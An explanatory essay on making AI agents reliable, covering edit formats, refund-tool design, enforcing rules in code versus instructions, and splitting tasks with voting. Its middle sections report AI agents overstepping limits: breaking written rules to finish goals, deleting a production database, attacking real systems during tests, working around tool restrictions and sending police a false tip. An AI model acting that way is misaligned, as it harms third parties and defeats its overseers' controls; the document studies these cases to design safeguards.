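An agent can change a file by rewriting the whole file, by giving line numbers and new text, or by quoting the old text and its replacement. Rewriting the whole file is simple but wasteful for a small change. With the two shorter formats, the agent must identify the right place exactly.

In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write edits in different formats and compared them on five sets of tasks.

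| Format | Average success |
|---|---|
| Changes located by line number | 14% to 38% |
| Changes located by quoting nearby text | 46% to 54% |
| Whole functions rewritten | 57% |
| Whole program rewritten | 57% |

Line-number formats did badly because a single miscount puts the change in the wrong place. Printing the numbers beside the code, as SWE-agent's viewer does, raised the worst format's score from 14% to 31%. Rewriting whole functions was as accurate as rewriting everything. The researchers suggest this is because a function is a natural unit of code, unlike a few lines cut from the middle of one.

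An edit that quotes the old text is ambiguous if that text appears more than once. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) converted 97 correct edits into this format, and 11 failed because the quoted text matched more than one place. A tool can handle this safely by rejecting the edit and requiring more of the surrounding text.

Developers have also tested formats on larger models, with conflicting results. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, @_can1357 (2026) labeled every line with a short code calculated from its contents. The agent names the code instead of quoting the line, and the tool rejects the edit if the line has changed since the agent read it. On 180 small JavaScript bugs, Grok Code Fast 1's success rate was 6.7% with a patch format designed for OpenAI's models and 68.3% with the line codes.

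nwyin's *Hashline vs Replace* compared a similar format with quoting the old text and found no advantage for it. Across three models and three programming languages, average success was 76% with the line codes and 79% with quotation. Each combination had only 20 tasks, so that gap could easily be chance. The most likely explanation for both results is that success drops sharply when a model can't write the format reliably, while the differences between workable formats are small and depend on the model and the language.

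### Two versions of an order lookup

These findings and the advice of experienced developers could shape, for example, the refund agent's order lookup. Suppose a customer mistypes order number 4417 as 4471.

| | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Name and inputs | query(table, id, options) | find_order(order_number) |
| Description | "Queries the database." | "Looks up one of this customer's orders. Changes nothing." |
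| Result for 4417 | 140 fields, including "amt: 3800", "st: 7" and a 36-character customer code | "One kettle, $38.00, delivered nine days ago, paid by card, nothing refunded yet." |
| Result for 4471 | "Error 22" | "This customer has no order 4471. Their orders are 4417 and 4390. Ask which one they mean." |

The most dangerous detail in the poor version is "amt: 3800". The database stores amounts in cents, but the payment tool might expect dollars. If it does, an agent that copies the number from one to the other will pay $3,800 for a $38 kettle, with two valid calls and no error message.

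The evidence for better error messages comes from a controlled experiment, but it used small models and a game. SWE-agent's viewer tests support shorter tool results, but they used GPT-4 Turbo, which is long out of date. Anthropic found that replacing long random identifiers with readable names made Claude noticeably more accurate at retrieving information, but it did not publish the size of the effect.

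Anthropic also recommends merging tools that an agent usually calls one after another. One of its examples replaces separate lookups for a customer, their transactions and staff notes with a single tool that returns the recent and relevant parts of all three. Such a tool would save the refund agent a few steps, but the advice is based on experience. A merged tool that returned every note since 2015 would also bring back the problem of long output.

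A tool that shortens its output may remove something the agent needs. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes a coding assistant whose harness compresses repetitive messages, such as progress reports, but leaves source code untouched and lets the agent retrieve the full original. For the order lookup, a second tool could return the complete record.

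The better error message should list only this customer's orders, so that a stranger can't use the agent to find out what other people have bought. Models also readily use the alternatives they see in an error message, so an agent might pick 4390 and refund a working toaster. The instruction to ask the customer makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

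## Do limits built into tools work better than instructions?

The better order lookup's error message ends with an instruction to ask which order the customer means, but nothing makes the agent follow it. A shop can enforce some rules through its tools. Suppose no refund may exceed the price the customer paid. The shop can write this rule in the agent's policy, program the payment tool to reject any request for a larger refund, or design the tool so that the agent cannot make such a request.

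### One rule in three forms

| Form of the rule | What the shop builds | What happens if the agent tries to refund $3,800 for the $38 kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A policy that says "Never refund more than the customer paid", and a tool that takes a card and an amount | The tool sends $3,800 |
| Rejection | A tool that takes an order number and an amount, and compares the amount with the order | The tool pays nothing and replies, "You can refund up to $38.00 on order 4417" |
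| No way to ask | A tool that takes an order number and an item, and reads the amount from the order | The agent can't enter an amount, and the tool sends $38 |

A tool that rejects excessive refunds has to compare each request with the price minus any earlier refunds, or the agent could pay $38 twice. If two copies of the agent handle the same complaint, each might pass the check before the other has paid, so the check and the payment must happen as a single operation. A maximum also doesn't prevent refunds that are too small. An agent that confuses dollars with cents could send 38 cents instead of $38.

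A tool that reads the refund amount from the order prevents all errors in the amount, as long as the order is right. It also prevents the agent from refunding half the price of a scratched kettle, which the shop may want to allow. The agent can still pick the wrong order, as it can with any form of the tool.

### Mistake-proofing in factories and homes

The Japanese industrial engineer Shigeo Shingo developed this approach for factories in the 1960s and called it poka-yoke, or mistake-proofing. In an early example, workers assembling a small switch sometimes left out one of its two springs. Shingo had them put two springs in a dish before starting each switch. If a spring was still in the dish at the end, the worker knew that the switch was incomplete. Other poka-yoke devices, such as a holder that accepts a part only the right way round, prevent mistakes instead of revealing them.

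In the 1980s, Don Norman, who brought affordances into design, described a related idea called a forcing function, a constraint that stops people from taking a step until they have done the one before. A microwave oven won't run with its door open, and many cash machines release the money only after the customer has taken back the card. A payment tool could work the same way by rejecting a refund until the agent has looked up the order.

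Anthropic's *Building effective agents* borrows Shingo's term in advising developers to "poka-yoke" their tools. The company's coding agent made mistakes with relative file paths, which give a file's location from the current folder. After the agent moved to another folder, the same path pointed somewhere else. Anthropic changed the tool to require absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system and point to the same place from any folder. Anthropic reports that the model then used the tool "flawlessly", but gives no error rates.

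### How often agents break written rules

No published experiment seems to have tested the same rule on the same agents both as an instruction and as a check in code. The closest studies each test only one of the two.

Putting a rule in an agent's instructions prevents most violations. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on tasks designed to provoke forbidden tool calls. The agent made such calls in more than 98% of tasks when it had no policy, and in 13% to 15% when the policy was in its instructions. A separate guard that judged each proposed call missed about 8% of the forbidden ones, but this figure is only roughly comparable because the guard judged a fixed set of calls instead of working alongside the agent. Unlike a check in code, the guard has to interpret the policy and can get it wrong.

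Where a rule appears makes a large difference. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. In one, the finance procedure required two signatures for a payment, and the payment tool showed that one was missing. The right response was to do the rest of the work, then stop and report the problem.

| Average share of runs that broke the rule | Ordinary task | Agent told to keep going until finished |
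|---|---|---|
| Rule stated in the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Same rule in an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents told to keep going broke a document rule, they had already seen the rule in a tool result 98.3% of the time. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason for breaking the rule.

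When told to keep going, GLM 5.3 broke rules given in documents in 1.0% of runs, while gpt-oss-120b did so in 89.7%. In every task, the goal conflicted with the rule, so violations should be much rarer in ordinary work. But the refund agent gets its policy on damaged goods through a tool, much as these agents got their rules from documents. The shop could make violations less likely, with almost no effort, by moving its most important rules into the agent's main instructions.

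Collecting written instructions in one place may not make agents much better at following them. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) tested coding agents on projects with many written policies about how to contribute. On average, agents broke 7.7 of the 22.6 policies that applied to each run. They still broke 6.6 when the policies were collected in one place.

If the agent can move money only through a tool that correctly checks the refund total, no refund can exceed the price, however the model behaves. We can conclude this without an experiment, but we need experiments to find out whether agents still finish their work when tools reject some of their actions.

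### What happens to completed tasks

Blocking forbidden actions in code would fix only some of the failures in customer-record systems. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), agents made 2,640 attempts at tasks that forbade certain actions. They fully succeeded in 66.8% of attempts and took a forbidden action in 232 (8.8%). Even if a check in code had turned all 232 into successes, the success rate would have risen only to about 76%. Most of the other failures came from not doing something the task required.

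Broad limits can also cause failures. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with full control of a computer and then under restrictions similar to those companies use. The strictest setting let agents contact only approved internet addresses and write to only a few folders, and gave them no administrator rights. The operating system enforced these limits, so the agents could not get round them by starting another program.

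All 12 agents solved fewer tasks and cost more to run.

| Agent's model | Change in success, percentage points | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 | +21.4% |

The restrictions made seven of the tasks impossible. This could lower an agent's score by at most about 8 points, so agents that lost more must also have done worse on tasks that were still possible. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 18 points in total, 15.3 of them when the researchers removed only its administrator rights.

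Davidovich and colleagues did not tell the agents about the restrictions, so an agent found out only when a command failed. Most of the additional failures were timeouts or wrong solutions, and few agents stopped early. Clear error messages might have prevented some of these failures, as they did in Ray and Goyal's text adventure games, but Davidovich and colleagues did not test this. A few faulty scoring programs made the losses look slightly larger than they were.

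A refund limit should interfere with an agent's work much less than these restrictions on file and network access, which affect nearly everything a coding agent does. The refund limit matters only when an agent requests a refund above it. Narrower controls also interfered less in earlier work. Davidovich and colleagues describe Progent, a system that limits what individual tool calls can do and largely preserved agents' ability to finish their tasks.

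### A shop run by Claude

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by chat. Its written instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

The shop lost money. The agent quoted prices without research and sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free products. After one employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all of the customers, the agent announced a plan to end discount codes, then began offering them again within days. Its instructions gave it a goal, but nothing in the checkout system stopped it from selling below cost.

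Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the agent's business did much better and weeks with losses largely disappeared. The company counts "forcing" the agent to follow procedures among its most effective changes. Before replying to a request for a new product, the agent had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Prices went up and delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

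However, Anthropic introduced this procedure by changing the agent's prompt, so it was an instruction rather than a forcing function in Norman's sense. The agent could still have quoted a price without checking. A quotation tool that required a supplier's price and rejected any quote below it would be a forcing function. The second shop did have one firm limit, since the agent had no access to a payment system for buying stock and a person had to make each purchase.

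We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the procedure. Anthropic also replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave the agent a system for tracking customers, better web search, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. The employees who bought from the shop had also grown tired of pressing the agent for deals. Anthropic made many of these changes over the same months, and no second shop kept the old procedure for comparison.

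Anthropic also added another agent as chief executive to control the shop's spending. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic points out that both agents used the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses. A minimum price enforced by the checkout software would have applied no matter what customers said to either agent.

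### An instruction to leave a database alone

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database, which held the live data for an application. Rabanser and colleagues note that the agent's instructions forbade this. The agent also had enough access to delete the database, so nothing stopped it when it ignored the instructions.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company had begun automatically separating development databases from production databases. An agent confined to the development database can still ignore an instruction, but it can delete only test data. Backups can also limit the damage, though they don't prevent the deletion.

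A single case shows how much damage a rare violation of such instructions can do when an agent has more access than its task requires, but it is weak evidence of how often violations happen. If an agent deletes the wrong database once in 10,000 sessions, a test of 100 sessions will probably miss the problem, while a company that runs 50,000 sessions a year can expect about five such deletions.

### A limit that did not exist

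Designers can also believe that a limit is in place when it isn't. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, and Anthropic had found a fourth by September 2026. The tests asked the models to break into a fictional target, and the prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but the test environments were connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributed this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a company that helped it run the tests.

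None of the prompts said which systems the models were allowed to attack. This would have mattered less if the test environment had been sealed, but the models could reach systems outside it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that one target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because it could reach the company's systems from the test network.

Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also blames the models, which tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their tasks recklessly. When the researchers reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often, though it still sometimes did. Clear information about what is allowed can therefore help when a technical limit fails.

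Some tasks require internet access, so isolation isn't always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

Designers can check whether a limit works by trying to break it. The software that Davidovich and colleagues built tested every restriction before each run and did not start the agent if any restriction failed. The shop could do the same by requesting a $39 refund on a test order for a $38 kettle. If the payment tool accepts the request, the refund agent should not start. The shop would need to repeat this test after every software update, since someone could remove the check by accident.

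### Prohibitions with gaps

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases, which the company says had minimal real-world impact. Claude models exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and limits in a tool for reading web pages. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a model unable to complete a task "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

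These cases show that a limit in one tool may only change the route an agent takes if the agent has another way to reach the same result. The shop's maximum refund would achieve little if the agent could also issue unlimited store credit or edit the price in the order database. The check is therefore safest at a point every route passes through, such as the payment service, and any tool that can create credit needs its own limit.

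Written prohibitions can have gaps too. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited actions such as logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model sent the police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, which Anthropic discovered more than two months later.

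A longer list would have covered that form but not the next case nobody had thought of. The alternative is to list what the agent may do and block everything else. For this test, the list could have allowed the model to read any page but submit forms only on practice websites. This approach tends to fail by blocking harmless actions that the designer forgot to include. Anthropic chose a much broader limit. By the time it published the October report, it had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

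Some cases are hard to anticipate in either kind of list. In the second shop, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. A designer would be unlikely to write a rule about onions, but a general requirement for a person to approve unusual contracts would have covered this case.

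### When the refund rule is wrong

The refund rule also has exceptions. Suppose the customer paid $38 for the kettle and another $9 to send it back. The shop owes $47, but a strict limit prevents the agent from paying more than $38.

The shop can estimate whether the limit is worth the extra work. Suppose it makes 10,000 refunds a year, averaging $38, and 200 of them should exceed the purchase price. If staff spend five minutes on each of those, the limit adds about 17 hours of work a year. Without it, an agent that mistakes cents for dollars once in 1,000 refunds would overpay by about $37,600 a year. Sending every refund above $20 to staff would catch the same mistakes, but staff would then have to handle most refunds themselves.

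A limit can also be wrong because of missing information. An employee might already have refunded the kettle by bank transfer without recording it in the order database. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies cases like this, where an agent can't follow a rule because the relevant facts are not in its context. A better-worded policy wouldn't help, but a payment tool that also checked the bank records could reject the second refund. A tool that checked only the order database would miss the first refund, just as the agent would.

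The shop needs some way around the limit for legitimate exceptions, but an override that the agent can use alone would weaken the rule again. Many of the tools in Lee and colleagues' tests had an emergency option that the rules allowed only in certain situations. The most common kind of violation was using such an option after the normal route was blocked, which accounted for 52 of the 178 violations they examined closely.

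The payment tool could instead require approval from a member of staff. To check for approval, it needs a record that ordinary code can read, because an agent might misread a chat message or report an approval that never happened. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) added a tool to a customer-service test that lets the agent ask for the user's permission and returns the answer as structured data. The refund agent could use a similar tool to request $47 and explain the postage, and the payment service would send the money only after a manager had approved that amount for that order.

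## Does cutting a task into small decisions make an agent more reliable?

A payment tool can stop an agent from refunding too much, but it can't check whether the agent refunded the right order. One way to reduce errors of judgement like this is to divide a task into small decisions, show the model only what it needs for each one, and check every answer before going on. In 2025, a small, cheap model made more than a million decisions in a row without an error using this method. But the task was a puzzle with a known solution, and dividing up ordinary work has had mixed results.

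### A million correct moves

In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, with a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. Models that tried to write out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

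Meyerson and colleagues' MAKER system solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with separate model calls for each move. Each call contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. The model replies with a move and the resulting position, and the harness copies both into the next call. Because no call contains the rest of the history, old mistakes can't accumulate in the context.

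For each move, the harness collects answers until one leads every other by k votes. With k = 3, gpt-4.1-mini got every move right. It is a small model that doesn't do long reasoning before it answers.

### What a lead of k votes buys

Suppose each answer is correct with probability p and, as a worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other. Take any run of votes that ends with the correct answer two ahead, such as right, wrong, right, right. Swapping every vote gives wrong, right, wrong, wrong, which ends with the wrong answer two ahead. The first run has two more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))² times as likely as the second. Every winning run pairs up with a losing run in this way. For a lead of k, the odds that the correct answer wins are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, which makes its probability

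1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

All s moves have to be right, so by the usual compounding, the chance of finishing the task without an error is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

At p = 99%, the odds of being correct are 99 to 1 for a single answer and 970,299 to 1 for an answer with a lead of three. Even at the higher odds, a million moves would contain about one error on average.

| Lead required | Success over 1,048,575 moves, p = 99% | p = 99.9% |
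|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | About 0% | About 0% |
| 2 | About 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | Over 99.99% |

Each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds of a correct move by 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. Each answer adds 2p − 1 to the correct answer's lead on average, so reaching a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) answers. At p = 99%, a lead of four takes about 4.1 answers per move. Even a model that is right only 90% of the time would have a 98% chance of solving the whole puzzle with a lead of eight, which takes about ten answers per move.

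### Why each call decides only one move

A harness could save calls by asking for several moves at once and voting on the whole sequence. But two answers then count as the same only if every move matches. A sequence of m moves is entirely correct with probability p^m, and most of the wrong sequences go wrong in different places, so they rarely match anything. For the same lead, Meyerson and colleagues' formula multiplies the cost per move by

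1 / p^(m − 1)

| Moves per call | Cost per move at p = 99%, compared with one move per call |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 2.7 times |
| 500 | 150 times |
| 1,000 | 23,000 times |

Asking for ten moves at a time would hardly matter. At 1,000 moves, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and all the others would add to the cost while the harness waited for correct answers that matched. The formula therefore allows pieces of more than one move, as long as they are short enough that the model usually gets every move in a piece right.

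### Throwing away suspect answers

MAKER discards any answer that runs past 750 tokens or has the wrong format and requests a new one, which is a simple way to catch confused answers. In the experiment, about 1 in 1,000 short answers was wrong, but the error rate jumped to around 10% for answers longer than about 700 tokens. In one example, the model misread the disks early on, went back and forth about whether the rules made sense, and reached an earlier limit of 2,048 tokens before finishing its answer.

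Few answers were that long, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate. It helped more on moves where the model tended to repeat a mistake. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both be wrong on only one or two of the million moves. When long answers were allowed and a program repaired bad formatting, both votes were wrong much more often. Discarding suspect answers removed some of these double errors.

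A shop could apply the same rule to its monthly reconciliation. If the model names two orders for one payment or leaves out a field, the harness can discard the answer instead of guessing what the model meant. A length limit needs more care, because a reasoning model may write a lot when the case is hard.

Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. The wrong answers moved disk 13 onto a peg as if disk 14 were on top, when disk 14 was at the bottom. The top disk was number 2, so the move was illegal. The correct answer won partly because the wrong answers gave different resulting positions, which split their votes. A few lines of code could have rejected the illegal move immediately, but MAKER checked only the format of answers.

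### When voting can work

A short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi without a model. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a long procedure, separately from whether it can devise one. Their method therefore depends on someone already knowing the strategy. The information needed for the next decision must also be compact enough to pass on in full. The harness must be able to detect when two answers are the same, and the correct answer must be more likely than any single wrong one.

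Matching a payment to an order can meet these conditions, because the answer is an order number, which is easy to compare with another. Replying to an upset customer doesn't meet them, because no two emails will be identical and several may be good. Choosing a strategy is even harder to fit to these conditions. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues had the model divide up long multiplications itself and vote on both the divisions and the answers. It reached 100% accuracy for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit ones, but multiplication, like payment matching, has a single correct answer, so a harness can easily compare the model's answers.

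### A few hard steps can defeat the vote

The last of those conditions fails more easily than one might expect. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried one-move calls on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which a row of n red checkers faces a row of n blue ones with one empty cell between them. The player has to swap the two sides by sliding and jumping, which takes only 195 moves with 13 checkers on each side. The researchers supplied the strategy, as in MAKER, and required a lead of three votes.

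The model o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves. But on boards with 12 or more checkers per side, a few moves went wrong more than half the time. Most of these mistakes were in copying out the new position rather than choosing the move. A long row of red checkers appears in the text as the same letter repeated, and the model would leave one out. Different models had trouble with different positions.

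To see what voting does on such a step, suppose the correct answer has a 40% chance and one particular wrong answer has 60%. With a single answer, the step is right 40% of the time. With a lead of three it is right 23% of the time, with a lead of five 12%, and with a lead of ten under 2%. More votes make the harness more certain of the model's favourite answer, which here is wrong. (If the 60% were spread over many different wrong answers, the correct one could still win.)

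Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, also called LEAD, has the model look ahead. The harness samples the next move several times and accepts it if all the samples agree. If they differ, the harness has the model generate eight-move sequences from both the current position and the previous one. It discards any sequence that contradicts moves already accepted. Each remaining sequence counts as a vote for the answer it implies for the disputed move, and the harness accepts the first answer to lead by three votes.

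Starting a call earlier helps because a model can get a move right when it reaches it partway through a sequence but wrong when the call starts there. On one board, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right 50% of the time when the call started at that move, 74% when it started one move earlier, and 100% when it started two moves earlier.

| Checkers per side | One answer per move | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
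| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

These are o4-mini's success rates. When the researchers stopped combining sequences from different starting points, success with 13 checkers fell from 76% to 0%, so that part of the method mattered most. LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution on that board, compared with 1.5 million for voting. It doesn't always beat plain voting, since on one board size the open model Qwen3-235B solved every puzzle with voting but only 84% with LEAD. LEAD can also fail when a model is consistently wrong, because the harness doesn't look ahead if every first reply makes the same mistake.

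Pushkin and Abbé suggest what may be a much simpler fix for this puzzle, which is to number the checkers, like the disks in the Towers of Hanoi, so that a missing one is easier to notice. They didn't test this. A tool that updated the board would remove the copying errors, but the experiment didn't allow tools because its purpose was to study the models' own abilities.

### Five decisions about tax

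The steps in ordinary work vary more than those in either puzzle. In Santos's tax experiment, each of the 40 sales required five decisions: classifying the goods, working out which country's rules applied, finding the rate, checking for exemptions, and deciding whether the seller or the customer had to account for the tax. Conventional code assigned these decisions to one, two, three or five workers, each a separate agent that saw only what it needed for its part. The tools, checks and model stayed the same. Santos also tested a free agent that handled the whole sale without the code directing it.

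| Arrangement | Accuracy | Tokens per sale | Accuracy with one false record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free agent | 75.5% | 11,900 | 56.0% |
| One worker | 72.0% | 11,300 | 40.5% |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 14,600 | 34.5% |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 13,600 | 34.5% |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 15,800 | 31.0% |

The middle of the range looks best, but 40 sales are too few to be sure. Santos had decided in advance that a middle arrangement would count as best only if it clearly beat both extremes. Two workers beat five by 6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 12.5, so the result did not meet that standard. Two workers also used more text than the free agent, but when Santos gave the free agent a longer prompt to compensate, it improved by only one point. The remaining gap could still be due to chance.

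Dividing the job moved many of the errors to the step where the workers' results were combined. When the free agent got a sale wrong, its first error was usually about which country's rules applied (30 of 49 cases). With two workers, this was never the first error. With five, the first error in 39 of 46 wrong sales came at the final decision, where a worker had to combine four records that other workers had written.

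The single worker achieved the study's highest accuracy when Santos forced it to time out and start again. Its accuracy rose to 88%, at nearly three times the usual cost. According to Santos, the restarts gave the system several complete attempts, which its checks then filtered. Nobody had predicted this effect of the study's design, and it needs to be replicated, but it suggests that redoing a whole job may sometimes help as much as splitting it up.

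### Fixed workflows and free agents

Santos's code divided the work and also fixed its order. In a fixed workflow, a developer decides which steps happen and when, and the model only does the work inside each step. A free agent chooses its own next step. Companies seem to prefer fixed workflows. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found predefined workflows in 16 of 20 case studies, mostly because teams wanted control and reliability. These are the choices of cautious companies, though, and don't show that fixed workflows work best.

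Some evidence supports their choice. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a system called Agentless fixed software bugs more effectively than agents that chose their own steps. It always located the fault, repaired it and tested the repair, in that order. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) compared an agent with an ordinary script on a healthcare website. Both navigated the site equally well, but the script classified medical exams more accurately (98.9% against 96.5%). The script's accuracy also changed by less than half a percentage point between two rounds of testing, while the agent's changed by 3.5 points.

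*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Three models translated COBOL programs into Python with the same prompts and tools, and the only difference was whether code fixed the order of steps or the model chose what to do next. The fixed order used up to 3.5 times fewer tokens. It also got a slightly higher share of test results right on average, and its worst runs were slightly better. But the models were more likely to produce a program that passed every test when they chose the steps themselves. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did so 93.7% of the time, against 91.0% with the fixed order, and the gaps for the other two models were similar. Lwin and Kumar emphasise the stability of the fixed order, but someone who can only use a program that works completely might reasonably let the model choose the steps and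 pay for the extra tokens.

Reliability also depends on who writes the workflow. In *AgentOrch*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models write a complete workflow for each of 650 business procedures before seeing any actual data, and compared this with working step by step. Working step by step was more accurate with every model but took about 23 times as many model calls. The accuracy gap was 41 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and under 9 for Claude Opus 5. Many of the written workflows failed because they contained invalid inputs or invalid references to earlier results, errors that a program could detect before running the workflow. When models built the workflow one piece at a time, with a check after each piece, accuracy rose by an average of 10 points across six models, although it fell for one small model.

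Sometimes it works best to give the model a single decision and leave everything else to code. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) asked models to answer questions about software that required a specialised query language. In one version the model wrote the query, in another it filled in a short form that ordinary code turned into a query, and in the last a free agent used search tools. The form did best with every model. Qwen 2.5 72B answered 58% of the questions correctly with the form, 43% when writing queries and 25% as a free agent, which also used about eight times as many tokens. The comparison somewhat favours the form, because Narasimhan had built it to cover all 20 test questions, and the models were old. The form could not have produced an answer to a question that didn't fit it.

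### What goes missing between the parts

Giving the model one piece of a procedure at a time can also do harm. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 act as a customer service agent for simulated customers. In one version, the harness gave the model only the current stage's instructions and used an extra model call to choose the next stage. In the other, the model had the entire procedure in its context and decided for itself what to do next.

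| Conversations that failed | One stage at a time | Whole procedure in context |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 24% | 11.5% |
| Technical support | 9% | 0.5% |
| Insurance claims | 17% | 5% |

When the system worked through one stage at a time, it looped, skipped stages or ended conversations too early. In one case it asked the same question three times. If it misjudged the type of an insurance claim at the start, it then asked the wrong questions and applied the wrong coverage rules. Language models judged these conversations, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a second model from another company also rated the undivided version higher on task success, accuracy and consistency. The result doesn't apply to every fixed workflow, because here a model still chose the route. Code that read the claim type from a form would not have misjudged it.

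MAKER avoids this kind of loss because the position of the disks contains nearly everything the next call needs. A conversation with a customer has no such summary. If the customer mentions in passing that the kettle was a gift, the worker that identifies the order may leave this out, and the worker that makes the refund will then send the money to the wrong person.

Handoffs can cancel most of the benefit of dividing a job into smaller pieces. As a rough illustration, suppose a job has five decisions and one agent gets each wrong 6% of the time, so it succeeds on 73% of jobs. If dividing the job among five workers halves the error rate to 3%, success rises to 86%. But if each of the four handoffs also has a 3% chance of losing something important, success is only 76%. Two workers would need only one handoff, which may be why the middle arrangements did well in Santos's study.

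Handoffs also pass mistakes on. Santos's false record cost 31.5 points of accuracy with one worker and 46 to 48.5 points with two or more. The systems with several workers replaced the false record in more than three-quarters of cases, but by then other workers had often used it, and the replacement could be wrong too. (The free agent's smaller loss is not quite comparable, because Santos altered its record only after it had finished the rest.)

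How much dividing a task hurts performance depends on whether the parts need each other's results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with four ways of organising several agents. On planning tasks, where each step constrained the next, all four did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. On web research, where agents can search in different places at once, one of the four did 9% better than a single agent.

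### Errors that no single part can see

Suppose the shop has one worker for refunds and another for replacements. The customer with the cracked kettle asks for "a refund or a new one", and each worker grants one half of the request. Both followed their rules, and a check on either worker's output would pass, but the customer now has both a new kettle and a $38 refund. Voting wouldn't help, because each worker gave the right answer to the question it received. The shop needs a check on the whole order, such as a rule in the order database that one item can't have both a refund and a replacement.

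*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses a related problem using mathematical methods that engineers use to recover lost data. It treats a task as many small claims, linked by checks that each cover a few of them. If one claim has no answer, a check can often work it out from the others. But some groups of missing answers can't be recovered this way. For example, suppose the reconciliation agent can't read two payments and knows only that they add up to $90. Further discussion between workers won't reveal either amount, but looking up one payment on the bank statement gives both.

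Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that adding suitable cross-checks can free all small groups of this kind. Their theory assumes that a part may fail to answer but never gives a wrong answer, so it covers timeouts and unreadable files but not a confident mistake like Santos's false record.

### Finding the hard steps first

If the model is 99% accurate on each payment in the shop's 1,000-payment reconciliation, the voting formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect month with a lead of three votes, using about 3,060 model calls. But if the model has only a 40% chance of getting one of those payments right, perhaps because the supplier writes dates in the American order, the chance of a perfect month drops to 23%, and requiring a larger lead lowers it further.

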